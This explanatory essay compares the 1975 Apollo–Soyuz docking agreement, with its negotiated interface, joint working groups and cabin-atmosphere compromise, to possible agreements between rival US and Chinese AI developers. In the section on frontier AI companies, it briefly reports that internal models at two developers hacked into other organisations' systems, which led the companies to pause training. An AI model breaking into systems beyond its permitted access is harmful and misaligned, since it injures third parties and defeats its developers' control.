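# The Apollo–Soyuz docking agreement as a model for technical agreements between rival AI developers

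## The 1975 flight, today's AI developers and the comparison between them

The Apollo–Soyuz Test Project, flown by the United States and the Soviet Union in July 1975, was the first crewed space mission conducted jointly by two countries. An American Apollo spacecraft carrying three astronauts docked in Earth orbit with a Soviet Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts, and for about two days the crews visited each other and ran experiments. Each country had built its own spacecraft and its own half of the docking mechanism. The two sides had negotiated the interface where the halves met, including the dimensions and signals that both had to match. The project is therefore a possible model for agreements between rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who also build their systems separately and distrust each other.

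### The space race up to 1972

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the Soviet and American governments treated spaceflight as a contest for prestige, and both space programmes had close ties to the military. The Soviet Union put the first human in orbit in April 1961. A month later President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. The Soviet Union also tried to reach the Moon but failed to land anyone there. The Diplomat (2025) attributes the failure to the death in January 1966 of Sergei Korolev, who had held the programme together, and to the N1 Moon rocket, which failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Soviet planners turned to orbital stations instead.

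The American programme was shrinking too. *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond* (Gangale, 2026) recounts that NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal year 1966 and then dropped steeply. Congress would not pay for more Saturn V Moon rockets than the fifteen already on order. By 1972 the United States had already won the race to the Moon, and neither side had to give up a lead to dock with the other.

### Talks, agreement and flight

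Proposals for a joint flight predated the Apollo–Soyuz project. Kennedy suggested a joint Moon expedition to Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev turned him down. According to ZNetwork, he worried that a joint expedition would expose Soviet defence systems. Lower-level talks between Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoli Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences began in March 1962 but led only to joint scientific studies.

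NASA's *50 Years Ago* describes the talks that led to the docking. In October 1970 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, took four colleagues to the Soviet Union to discuss a universal docking system. George Low, NASA's acting head, went to Moscow in January 1971 and proposed building one for Apollo and Soyuz, with a joint flight to be considered within five years. That June a Soviet delegation of nineteen spent a week in Houston. The engineers concluded that a mission looked feasible and listed three versions: an Apollo docking with a Soyuz, an Apollo docking with a Soviet Salyut space station, or a Soyuz docking with the American station Skylab. In November the two sides met again in Moscow, split into working groups and drew up a timetable for a flight in mid-1975.

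Low and his project director, Glynn Lunney, returned to Moscow in April 1972 to settle how the two sides would manage the project. The Americans accepted a Soviet request to use a Soyuz and drop the more complex Salyut mission. The two sides signed these terms on 6 April, which allowed the flight to go on the agenda of the coming summit. On 24 May, President Richard Nixon and Premier Aleksei Kosygin signed an agreement on cooperation in space that included an article providing for the docking. The technical talks had begun a year and a half earlier, although both governments had their own reasons for wanting a political agreement during the period of eased tension known as détente.

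Both spacecraft took off on 15 July 1975, Soyuz first and Apollo about seven and a half hours later. Thomas Stafford commanded Apollo, with Vance Brand and Donald "Deke" Slayton as his crew. Alexei Leonov, the first person to walk in space, commanded Soyuz, with Valery Kubasov as his crewmate. The spacecraft docked on 17 July. About three hours later the crews opened the hatches, and Stafford and Leonov shook hands on live television.

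The delay arose because Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz normally held ordinary air at full pressure, so the crews could not simply open a door between them. Apollo carried up an airlock, the docking module, to let them pass between the two atmospheres. According to Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'* (2025), the cosmonauts lowered their cabin pressure to two-thirds of an atmosphere before docking, and the astronauts then shut themselves in the module and added nitrogen until its air matched that in Soyuz.

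The crews exchanged visits and closed the hatches on 18 July. The next day the ships separated, and Apollo moved between Soyuz and the Sun to make an artificial eclipse, which let the Soviet crew photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere. The crews then practised docking again. By Leonov's account, Slayton fired a thruster by mistake during these manoeuvres and nearly damaged the Soyuz. Soyuz landed on 21 July and Apollo three days later. During Apollo's descent, toxic thruster gas entered the cabin through a vent that had been left open. Brand passed out twice, and all three astronauts spent two weeks in hospital.

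### The companies that build frontier AI

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are programs that acquire their abilities by training on very large amounts of data. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability. In policy writing, "frontier" also implies danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a 2023 definition, under which frontier models are those whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

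Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights, and whoever has them can run the model and modify it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, stress that, unlike a weapon, a model can be copied without limit at no cost by anyone who holds it. Running the copies still takes processing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips, and training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. Some developers keep their weights closed and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download (open weights) and cannot take them back afterwards. Nothing comparable existed in 1975, when an engineer with the full drawings of a docking ring would still not have had a rocket.

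Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools and other software with little step-by-step direction, have made the risks much easier to picture. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

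Developers look for such behaviour with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation may measure whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it usefully helps someone make a biological weapon. Evaluations about biological weapons are awkward to share with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that they involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to the other side.

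As of December 2026, the leading American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three keep the weights of their best models closed. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and large technology groups such as Alibaba. Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. The heads of several of these companies now talk openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety"), quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling for immediate action on the risks of AGI, and finds a similar concern in recent remarks by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai.

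The rivalry has two levels, which the Center for American Progress calls "dual AI races". Companies compete for customers inside each country, and the American and Chinese governments compete for economic and military advantage. The American government accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the output of stronger ones. The Chinese government objects to American export controls on advanced chips.

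For Apollo–Soyuz, only the two governments had to agree, because companies such as North American Rockwell, which built Apollo, worked under contract to NASA. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic might reach an agreement without any government's involvement, and the US and Chinese governments might reach one that their companies resist. The timing also differs. Low negotiated after the Moon race was over, whereas the US and Chinese governments were still racing when they agreed to open a dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that year that "whoever wins AI, wins".

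### An interface and a safety standard

An agreed interface makes two systems fit, and an agreement on the diameter of a docking ring is more or less self-enforcing. If one side machines its ring to the wrong diameter, the rings will not latch, and both sides will find out at the first joint test. The side at fault will have put at risk a mission that it wanted and was paying for.

An agreed safety standard tests or limits what each party does inside its own system, often where the other party cannot look. Complying may be burdensome, and a party may benefit from breaking the standard. For example, a developer that has promised to run a certain evaluation before every release could skip it, release its model a month early, and face no consequences unless somebody noticed.

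Apollo–Soyuz was mainly an interface agreement, with some safety standards attached. Each side analysed the hazards in its own spacecraft and gave the analysis to the other side for review. Neither side gave up a rocket, a station or a line of research. Two of the other agreements Nixon signed at the same Moscow summit, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first strategic arms limitation agreement, were restraint agreements, in which each power accepted limits on weapons it could otherwise have built. They needed a means of checking compliance that a docking ring did not. The lower cabin pressure in Soyuz falls somewhere between the two kinds of agreement, because the Soviet side changed how it ran its own ship, but only for this flight and only so that the crews could move between the two spacecraft.

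Some proposals for AI agreements concern common technical formats, so that one company's agents can work with another company's software. Others concern restraint. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The docking agreement could be a sound guide to shared formats but a poor one to limits on capability. Or some of its working methods, such as joint testing and the exchange of hazard reports, might be useful even where the incentives of 1975 are missing.

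### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have discussed Apollo–Soyuz in connection with AI. The clearest example is *From Russia With Love*, a May 2026 essay by the economist Stephen Roach on scientific collaboration between the United States and China. Roach treats the 1975 docking as the start of a lasting partnership that led to the International Space Station, and names AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion as fields where the United States and China could build something similar. In his view, the station worked because its designers made each side dependent on the other. Russia supplied the thrust and the United States supplied the solar power, so neither could run the station alone or leave it easily.

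That argument draws on the space station and does not fit the docking very well. Apollo and Soyuz depended on each other for two days and then flew home separately. The partnership was not continuous either, as no American flew in space again until 1981 and joint flights resumed only in the 1990s. In Astronomy, the historian Michael Neufeld described the 1975 mission as "a Cold War one-off détente circus". A reader who replied to Roach's essay objected that the space station was a bounded project with high sunk costs, while AI is at once an industry, a military capability and a source of economic power. The reader added that Washington increasingly treats dependence on China in such fields as a security risk in itself.

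Other writers want to repeat Apollo–Soyuz with China in space. Roger Cochetti's 2023 article in The Hill, *Another Cold War, another space race*, called for a new joint venture as a public signal that confrontation need not end in war. Clayton Swope's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, published by CSIS, makes the narrower proposal that the two countries ensure their spacecraft can dock with each other, for crew safety. Swope chose this partly because it would involve only technology and skills that China already has. Fewer AI proposals would meet that condition.

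Comparisons with the space race as a whole are easier to find, and mostly discouraging. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, judge that a race to general AI may be harder to manage than the space race was. Losing the space race meant losing pride and some military advantage, whereas losing an AI race might be catastrophic. It is also doubtful whether AI development can be monitored reliably, as launch sites can be by satellite. They thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that small groups could gather the resources to build such a system; if they could, a large joint project would be less attractive. The cost of frontier development supports that judgement. Goldstein and Salib call the compute and energy costs immense and suggest that the work might eventually need state-level investors. Burrows,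 in *Beyond the Space Race*, adds that the space race had milestones everyone could recognise, such as a landing on the Moon, whereas AI development has no finish line. If so, rival developers may never reach a pause like the one in which Low and his Soviet counterparts met for talks.

Bucknall and colleagues come closest to drawing the distinction between interfaces and limits, although they mention space only in passing, citing the International Space Station as a case of rivals pooling resources. They ask which areas of AI safety research rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, leaking secrets or enabling sabotage. They find that research on shared protocols and on ways of verifying agreements is well suited to such sharing. They leave the benefits of cooperation to later work, so their finding concerns what rivals could safely do together and gives little indication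 of whether they would choose to do it. In China Daily, Zhu's *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an interviewee who makes a similar point with a commercial model, mobile roaming, in which phones work abroad because the industry agreed on common standards.

Most of the literature compares AI agreements to nuclear weapons agreements rather than to Apollo–Soyuz. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of AI beyond human ability, calls the analogy with nonproliferation agreements "oft-employed" in *The Coalition* (2025) and argues that a defensive alliance of former rivals is a better one. Even writers who start from the détente of 1972 tend to pass over the docking. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* models cooperation on a research institute that the two blocs founded that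 year, which avoided trouble over espionage by doing no secret work.

One of the nuclear cases closely resembles the docking ring. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a warhead. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon. More complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share. According to research by Jeffrey Ding, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sharing it required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

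## What the docking agreement fixed and what it left to each side

By October 1970, when Gilruth's group flew to Moscow, each country could dock two of its own spacecraft. Both used the same general kind of hardware, but an Apollo could not have docked with a Soyuz. The engineers chose to design a new mechanism together and let each country build its own version, rather than adapt one side's hardware to fit the other's.

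### Why the existing hardware would not do

The existing hardware was the probe and drogue. One spacecraft carries the probe, a rod with latches at its tip. The other carries the drogue, a hollow cone that guides the tip to the centre, where the latches catch. According to NASA's *Docking*, a description of the Apollo equipment, a normal lunar flight used the pair twice, first on leaving for the Moon and again in lunar orbit. The command module had the probe both times, and the lunar module had the drogue.

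*The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project, reports that Caldwell Johnson, a spacecraft designer in Houston, explained the drawbacks of probes and drogues to the Soviet engineers at that first meeting (Ezell and Ezell, 1978). Two ships with probes cannot dock with each other, and neither can two ships with drogues. This had caused no trouble while each country planned its flights in advance and equipped its ships in matched pairs, but in a rescue the nearest ship might have the wrong half.

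Apollo's probe and drogue also blocked the passage between ships, so crews had to remove them before moving through. The first Soyuz mechanism had no passage, and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet docking specialist, told the Americans that leaving it out had saved development time. Ezell and Ezell report that he also described a newer version, not yet flown, in which the probe and drogue swung aside after docking.

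Johnson proposed moving the working parts to a ring around the edge of the tunnel and putting the same kind of ring on every ship, a design engineers call androgynous. Any ship could dock with any other, and either could be the active one, extending its ring to catch the passive one. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the benefit was that either side could come to the aid of a disabled ship from the other. Johnson also wanted a mechanism that would survive a badly aimed approach undamaged, so that the crew could try again.

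The idea was already seven years old. Houston engineers had proposed a ring and cone for Apollo in 1963, but NASA chose the probe and drogue. Johnson revived the idea in 1967 for the workshop that became Skylab, and NASA turned it down again because the existing hardware was good enough. American spacecraft docked only with each other, so the country had little to gain from a universal mechanism.

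Fitting the new Soyuz probe or drogue to Apollo would have been a cheaper way to fly a joint mission, and Ezell and Ezell note that it was on Johnson's list of studies for early 1971. It could have served for a single flight, but it would have kept the matched pairs of probe and drogue.

### A docking step by step

*Androgynous Peripheral Docking System (APDS)*, a bilingual Soviet text for the crews, lists the agreed limits within which the two ships had to meet. The ships had to approach each other at between 0.05 and 0.3 metres per second. Their centre lines could be up to 300 millimetres apart, and either ship could be tilted or rolled by up to 7 degrees relative to the other.

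*Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System*, Swan's paper from the company that built Apollo, describes how the ships' guide rings lined up. Before contact, the active ship extended its ring and the passive ship retracted its own. Each ring had three solid, petal-shaped guides, equally spaced and set at 45 degrees. As the rings met, the guides of one slid between those of the other and pushed the rings into line, both sideways and in rotation.

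Three capture latches on the active ring then caught three latches fixed to the body of the passive ship, a stage engineers called soft dock. Each capture latch could hold a 600-kilogram load. If fewer than three caught, those that had would release automatically, so the ships could not be left joined at only one edge.

At this point the ships were joined but still moving. Six shock absorbers, called attenuators, connected the active ring to its own ship, with one pair beneath each guide, and absorbed the energy of the impact. Once the motion had died down, the active ship pulled its ring back in and drew the other ship with it. The American motor could pull with a force of 1,950 kilograms. Toward the end of the retraction, a pin on each ship entered a socket on the other and corrected any remaining misalignment. The Americans altered their pins and sockets late in the project.

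Eight structural latches around the tunnel then closed, and the ships were in hard dock. Each latch had an active hook and a passive hook, and the active hooks of one ship gripped the passive hooks of the other. Swan gives a load of 4,370 to 7,374 pounds (about 1,980 to 3,340 kilograms) for each pair of hooks, so the eight pairs together pressed the ships against each other with a force of roughly 16 to 27 tonnes. This force squeezed two concentric seals on each ship against the matching seals on the other and made the tunnel airtight. The crews could pass through without removing any part of the mechanism.

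To separate, the active ship opened its hooks and then its capture latches, and springs pushed the ships apart. If the active ship could not let go, the passive ship could release its passive hooks and body latches. Neither crew had to rely on the other's mechanism to leave, which is valuable in an agreement between rivals.

Having two complete mechanisms also gave the crews a second way to dock. The Soviet text lists possible faults with Soyuz in the active role, such as a guide ring that would not extend or a capture that failed. The crew would first retry the step. If that did not work, they would retract the Soyuz ring and let Apollo take the active role.

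Apollo's docking mechanism was active for the first docking. Apollo touched Soyuz at about 0.25 metres per second, with their centre lines about 82 millimetres apart. The Soyuz mechanism was active for the practice docking two days later, so each country's hardware served in both the active and passive roles.

### The compromise of 1971

The launch shroud, which protects a spacecraft on its way through the atmosphere, limited the size of the docking mechanism. In Houston in June 1971, the Soviet docking specialist Valentin Bobkov sketched the problem for Johnson and several others. A docking system more than 1.3 metres across would not have fit under the existing Soyuz shroud, so the Soviet side would have had to design a new one and test its aerodynamics.

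NASA's planners for the Space Shuttle and a future station wanted a hatch 1.5 metres wide. Ezell and Ezell report that Lunney questioned this in August, since a large station was at least ten or fifteen years away, and that NASA settled on proposing 0.9 metres. The joint talks then showed that the Salyut station could not take a hatch much wider than 0.8 metres without great difficulty. The main structure of the American mechanism, as built, had an inner diameter of about 0.76 metres.

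The number of guides was a harder question. Johnson went to Moscow in November 1971 with a film of a working model, one metre across, that had four guides and hydraulic attenuators. He expected to have to sell the idea, but found that Syromyatnikov had been working on a variation of the same ring and cone since October 1970. The Soviet version had three guides and electromechanical attenuators, which absorbed the energy with moving parts and an electrical device.

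Each side had chosen its numbers of guides and attenuators based on how its own attenuators were most likely to fail, as Ezell and Ezell explain from an interview with Bill Creasy, who led the American mechanical designers. The Americans' hydraulic attenuators were most likely to leak, and a leaking one would collapse on impact, so the Americans wanted many of them. If eight attenuators share the load equally, one leak removes an eighth of the capacity, whereas with six it removes a sixth. Their studies had found that four guides and eight attenuators were best.

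The likely fault in an electromechanical system was that a pair of attenuators would freeze or bind, so adding a pair added another part that could jam. If each pair has the same small chance of jamming, the chance that at least one does is about a third higher with four pairs than with three. The Soviet engineers also objected because the electrical device they planned to use would work with six attenuators but not with eight.

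The two sides settled on three guides and six attenuators, and took the Soviet design as the baseline for further work. According to Johnson's memorandum on the meeting, the two designs did not conflict in principle, and the two sides chose the Soviet one because the Americans had no significant "engineering or hardware equity" in theirs, while the Soviet side had a good deal invested in its own. The American analysis favoured four guides, at least for hydraulic attenuators, and Johnson did not argue otherwise, but changing the American design would waste less work.

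This American account of the bargain was written by one of the people who made it, but it fits the hardware, which did not follow the Soviet design everywhere. The capture latches followed the design from Houston, while the structural latches and their ring followed the Soviet pattern, whose paired hooks had already worked on Soyuz and Salyut. The engineers had been calling the same assembly "ring and cone", "double ring and cone" and "ring and fingers", so they also agreed to say "ring" and "guides" from then on.

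### Common surfaces and separate mechanisms

The minutes of the Moscow meeting fixed the basic shape and dimensions of the guides but left each side free to design its own attenuators, as long as they met the requirement for absorbing docking forces. The Soviet engineers planned to adapt the electromechanical system of the Soyuz probe, and the Americans planned to use hydraulic attenuators similar to those on the Apollo probe. Both could keep using technology they had already flown and whose faults they knew.

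Swan writes that this approach led to "two distinctly different sets of hardware". The main differences, as Swan and the Soviet crew text describe them, were these:

| Task | What both sides had to match | Apollo | Soyuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing the impact | Contact limits and docking forces | Six hydraulic attenuators | Six rods with ball screws |
| Pulling the ring back | Sealing surfaces had to meet | Motor and steel cable, about 35 seconds in flight | Electric drive through the rods, up to six minutes |
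| Closing the structural latches | Eight pairs of hooks | About 8 seconds in flight | Up to five minutes |
| Releasing in an emergency | Either ship could let go alone | Duplicate electric actuators | Explosive charges |

A ball screw is a threaded shaft with ball bearings in the thread, which converts movement along the shaft into rotation. In the Soyuz mechanism, the same rods absorbed the impact and pulled the ring back, much as planned in the 1971 minutes. The American designers found it more practical to separate these jobs, so they added a cable to pull the ring back. Soyuz didn't need any changes, because the American ring that touched it was the same shape either way.

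Each side was free to design its own hardware except where its choices could affect the other's ship. If Apollo's attenuators had been too stiff, part of the shock of docking would have gone into Soyuz. The agreement therefore had to cover loads and performance as well as shapes. Likewise, the two countries jointly tested anything that affected the interface, including the dynamics of docking, and each separately tested other matters, such as whether its hardware could withstand launch conditions.

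This arrangement appeals to rivals because it required the two sides to share so little. Each side needed to know the shape of the other's guides and the forces that would come through them. It needed to know almost nothing about what was behind the other's docking ring, although in practice the engineers told each other much more than they had to.

Johnson considered assigning each part of the interface to one country to design. He rejected this because he expected that dividing up the parts would take as long as designing them.

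### From four drawings to a signed document

The 1971 minutes described a concept but did not give the dimensions needed to machine a docking ring. Syromyatnikov and three colleagues visited Houston from 27 March to 3 April 1972 to settle them. As Ezell and Ezell recount, the two teams worked at the same drafting table. Larry Ratcliff drew the capture ring and guides, Robert McElya supplied the details of the structural ring, and Yevgeniy Bobrov drew the structural latches. Another American, T. O. Ross, then checked all the dimensions against one another to make sure the parts would fit.

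The result was four sheets of drawings in a style that belonged to neither country but that both sides could read. The engineers updated the drawings five times, but Creasy recalled that the basic work needed only minor refinements and the addition of tolerances, the small errors in size that a part can have and still fit.

The engineers finished these drawings about seven weeks before Nixon and Kosygin signed the agreement that authorised the docking. In June 1972, once the project had formal status, the drawings became part of Interacting Equipment Document 50 004, "Apollo Soyuz Physical Interface Requirements". Each Interacting Equipment Document was a bilingual paper, signed by both sides, that fixed one part of the interface and used metric units. Representatives of both countries checked the translation as well as the technical content. The translation needed checking because some terms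 had no shared meaning. Swan mentions "dry lubricant" and "surface finish" as terms that took extra work.

A precise description of the interface also let each side imitate the other's half. Soyuz 16, a rehearsal flight in December 1974, carried a ring that Soviet engineers had made to match the American docking ring. The crew used it to test the latches and retraction of their own docking mechanism without an American spacecraft, according to Ezell and Ezell.

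### The docking module and the two atmospheres

The two spacecraft had different cabin atmospheres, a problem that a well-fitting docking ring did not solve. Soyuz normally held air, roughly 80 per cent nitrogen and 20 per cent oxygen, at about 760 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), the pressure at sea level, while Apollo held oxygen at 258 mm Hg.

Both choices dated from the early years of human spaceflight, and both were reasonable. As Ezell and Ezell explain, ordinary air was simple and kept the danger of fire low. Pure oxygen at low pressure suited the tight limits on weight and volume in Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft. Its pressure also roughly matched that of an astronaut's suit, so a crew could safely switch from cabin to suit oxygen in an emergency. But the Americans had to flameproof everything in the cabin.

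Johnson told the Soviet engineers in 1970 that NASA intended to use sea-level pressure in future spacecraft, which would have removed the difficulty. A flight with an existing Apollo still needed the docking module, an aluminium cylinder 3.15 metres long and up to 1.4 metres across, weighing about two tonnes. It had a hatch at each end and its own supplies of oxygen and nitrogen.

The module was a mechanical adapter as well. The end facing Soyuz had the new androgynous mechanism. The end facing Apollo had an ordinary drogue, and according to NASA's press kit for the flight, Apollo kept its standard probe. Clarke Covington, who presented the ground rules for the design in 1971, wanted the module to hold as much of the new equipment as possible so that NASA would have to change little in Apollo itself. The module also housed a radio that worked on the Soviet frequency.

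An airlock can change the air around a person quickly, but the body takes much longer to adjust. Nitrogen from the air dissolves in the tissues until its pressure there equals its pressure in the air. If the surrounding pressure then drops far enough, the nitrogen forms bubbles and causes decompression sickness, or the bends. The usual precaution is to breathe pure oxygen beforehand, which gradually flushes the nitrogen out. NASA's doctors wanted three to four hours of this "pre-breathing" before anyone who had been in the Soviet atmosphere entered Apollo. The engineers wanted less. Several such waits would have used up much of the two-day joint flight.

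A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. In Soyuz at its normal pressure, nitrogen made up 80 per cent of 760 mm Hg:

0.80 × 760 = 608 mm Hg

A cosmonaut's tissues would have held nitrogen at about 608 mm Hg. The total pressure in Apollo's cabin was 258 mm Hg, so the nitrogen would have been at about 2.4 times the pressure around him. The higher this ratio, the greater the risk that the nitrogen would form bubbles.

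In October 1972, the Soviet side proposed lowering the pressure in Soyuz while the ships were docked. The crew of Soyuz 16 rehearsed this by venting the cabin first to 540 mm Hg and later to 510. NASA's press kit gives 513 for the joint flight. Suppose that the oxygen stayed at its normal sea-level pressure of about 152 mm Hg, which is 20 per cent of 760. The rest of the air was nearly all nitrogen:

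- at 540 mm Hg: 540 − 152 = 388 mm Hg of nitrogen, and 388 ÷ 258 is about 1.5
- at 510 mm Hg: 510 − 152 = 358 mm Hg of nitrogen, and 358 ÷ 258 is about 1.4

The excess of tissue nitrogen over Apollo's cabin pressure therefore fell by roughly two-thirds, from 350 mm Hg to between 100 and 130. These figures leave out small amounts of water vapour and carbon dioxide, and they depend on keeping up the supply of oxygen. If the crew had only let air out, leaving the mixture at 80 per cent nitrogen, the ratio of tissue nitrogen to cabin pressure would have been 1.6 to 1.7, still much better than 2.4.

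Timing also mattered, because nitrogen in the body's tissues takes hours to settle at a new level after cabin pressure drops. On Soyuz 16, the rehearsal flight, the pressure was down to 540 mm Hg about eight and a half hours after launch. In the joint flight, Apollo docked nearly 52 hours after Soyuz launched. On the rehearsal's timetable, the cosmonauts would have spent some 43 hours losing nitrogen at reduced pressure by then. According to NASA's press kit, the lower pressure allowed transfers without the time-consuming pre-breathing.

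Ezell and Ezell report that the joint life-support group thought the most rational solution would have been to use the same cabin atmosphere in both ships, but Apollo could not operate above 325 mm Hg, and the fire rules for Soyuz allowed no more than 40 per cent oxygen. Running both ships at those limits would have left neither any margin and given the crews 130 mm Hg of oxygen (0.40 × 325), compared with 152 at sea level.

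Cabin air required both sides to accept changes that the docking ring had not. To run Soyuz at lower pressure, the Soviet engineers had to modify its oxygen generator, and they agreed to develop an emergency system for restoring cabin pressure. Some valves in the American docking module led to vents that opened into space. The Americans trusted the valve design and carried extra gas in case one failed, but the Soviet engineers wanted a second valve as a precaution. Ezell and Ezell link the Soviet engineers' general concern about leaks to Soyuz having no bottled gas to replace what it lost. In July 1972, the Americans revised the module's design to meet the Soviet objection to the valves.

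Two systems with perfectly matched connectors may still need internal changes if what passes between them can do harm. The same would be true of AI agents that exchange instructions or files.

Each crew kept control of its own ship throughout. Each operated its own spacecraft's hatch, and an American operated the docking module. The transfer plan always kept at least one member of each crew in its own ship. The planners made no provision for a spacewalk between the ships. If the docking module had failed while an astronaut was in Soyuz and a cosmonaut was in Apollo, each ship would have returned to Earth with whoever was on board.

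## How the two sides negotiated, tested and changed the design

The docking drawings of April 1972 specified the shape each country had to build, but the hardware took nearly three more years of design and testing before it was ready to fly. Neither country's engineers could give orders to the other's, so the two sides also needed a way to settle disagreements, check each other's work and change the design when something went wrong.

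### Who could decide

The Soviets suggested the joint Working Groups. At the October 1970 meeting in Moscow, Konstantin Feoktistov, a cosmonaut and spacecraft designer, gave Gilruth a list of technical questions that both sides would have to answer. Ezell and Ezell recount that he proposed dividing the questions among three groups, following a precedent that Dryden and Blagonravov had set in 1962. Group 1 covered the overall methods of rendezvous and docking, Group 2 guidance and communications, and Group 3 the docking mechanism and the tunnel. In July 1972 the two sides moved communications into a new Group 4 and life support into a new Group 5. Each group had an American and a Soviet chairman and kept its minutes in both languages.

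Two technical directors supervised the groups, Lunney for NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev for the Soviet side. RussianSpaceWeb's *Apollo and Soyuz dock in space* describes Bushuyev as deputy general designer at NPO Energia, the organisation that built Soyuz. The two directors formed the board that reviewed the docking design, and could send a problem back to the engineers for more work. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences still confirmed the results of the main meetings by letter.

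Caldwell Johnson had argued for giving engineers this kind of authority. In December 1971 he warned that the two sides could not finish a design by June if they relied on letters or meetings every few months. He wanted the key designers to meet often and informally, "each having authority to make technical decisions on the spot", as Ezell and Ezell quote him.

The White House gave NASA similar freedom. On 12 January 1971, a week before his trip to Moscow, Low met Henry Kissinger, Nixon's foreign policy adviser, and asked what he was allowed to negotiate. "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do," Kissinger replied, according to Ezell and Ezell. He asked only that NASA's people not encourage the idea that, because they could reach technical agreements with the Soviet Union, they could solve political problems too. Kissinger thought some astronauts had already encouraged this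 idea and made the diplomats' work harder.

Neither side could give the other orders. As Ezell and Ezell point out, the teams were equal partners and had to negotiate every engineering agreement. Lunney compared working with the Soviet specialists to taking on a new contractor, but a contractor has to follow NASA's instructions, and the Soviet team did not.

### The switch from Salyut to Soyuz

In April 1972, Low flew to Moscow with Lunney and Arnold Frutkin, NASA's head of international affairs. The White House had asked NASA not to publicise the trip, so Low's secretary bought his ticket from a commercial travel agent. Kissinger wanted a firm recommendation by 15 April on whether a joint flight was feasible. Low was already sure of the engineering, but he wanted to find out whether the two organisations could manage a joint project and keep to a timetable.

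Before they got to that question, Vladimir Kotelnikov, the acting president of the Academy, announced that the Soviet side no longer wanted to use a Salyut space station. Salyut had only one docking port, and adding another would be very difficult and expensive. He proposed a Soyuz instead and insisted that all the existing agreements would stand. The Americans were astonished. Low asked Lunney whether he saw any technical objection. Lunney could think of none, and Low accepted.

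The change simplified the flight, which now needed two coordinated launches instead of three. The crews could still visit each other, which mattered most to the public. Ezell and Ezell add that the change also suited NASA because it avoided drawing attention to a Soviet space station when the United States had none. The docking drawings, which the engineers in Houston had finished only the day before Kotelnikov spoke, still applied.

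Low then raised his own complaint, about the telephone. The signed results of the December 1971 meeting, which Jacob Smart of NASA sent to the CIA for comment (*Summary of Results of the Joint US/USSR Working Group Meetings*, Smart, 1971), included an American proposal for weekly calls between the project directors. Neither side would act on anything discussed in a call until a telex had confirmed it, which was a sensible precaution because they were speaking through interpreters. The Soviet side had agreed to study the proposal.

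Telephone calls could be awkward. One early call lasted about an hour and a quarter, and Ezell and Ezell reproduce its opening, in which the two sides repeatedly say hello and try to establish who is on the line. By April Low still had no satisfactory answer, and he told Kotelnikov that a joint mission would be very difficult if this lack of response was a sign of things to come. Kotelnikov promised to settle the matter at once. After much argument, the Americans got their regular contact, a scheduled call between the directors every two weeks from 24 April 1973.

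The rest of the negotiation went slowly. Low had hoped to agree on a detailed organisation plan, but the two sides ended up arguing over the wording of single sentences. Some passages that both sides seemed to have accepted in English meant something quite different after an interpreter translated them into Russian and back. Low reduced his demands to a list of principles. He said that without firm agreement on organisation, documents and schedule he might advise Nixon against the flight, but that he was willing to stay in Moscow until they agreed on the wording.

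The two sides agreed on seventeen points, which committed them to regular contact, a full schedule and a comprehensive programme of tests. During the flight, each country would control its own spacecraft and consult the other on decisions about the joint activities. If an emergency left no time to consult the ground, the commander of the ship where it happened would choose among courses of action planned beforehand.

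### The cost in time and language

At the July 1972 meeting in Houston, Pete Frank, the American chairman of Group 1, wrote in his notes, "Don't seem to be able to complete anything quickly." He complained that he could not trust the translations and that Russian took about twice as long to say as English. R. H. Dietz, who led the Americans in Group 4, noticed that written text caused many delays, while people usually understood a picture or diagram immediately.

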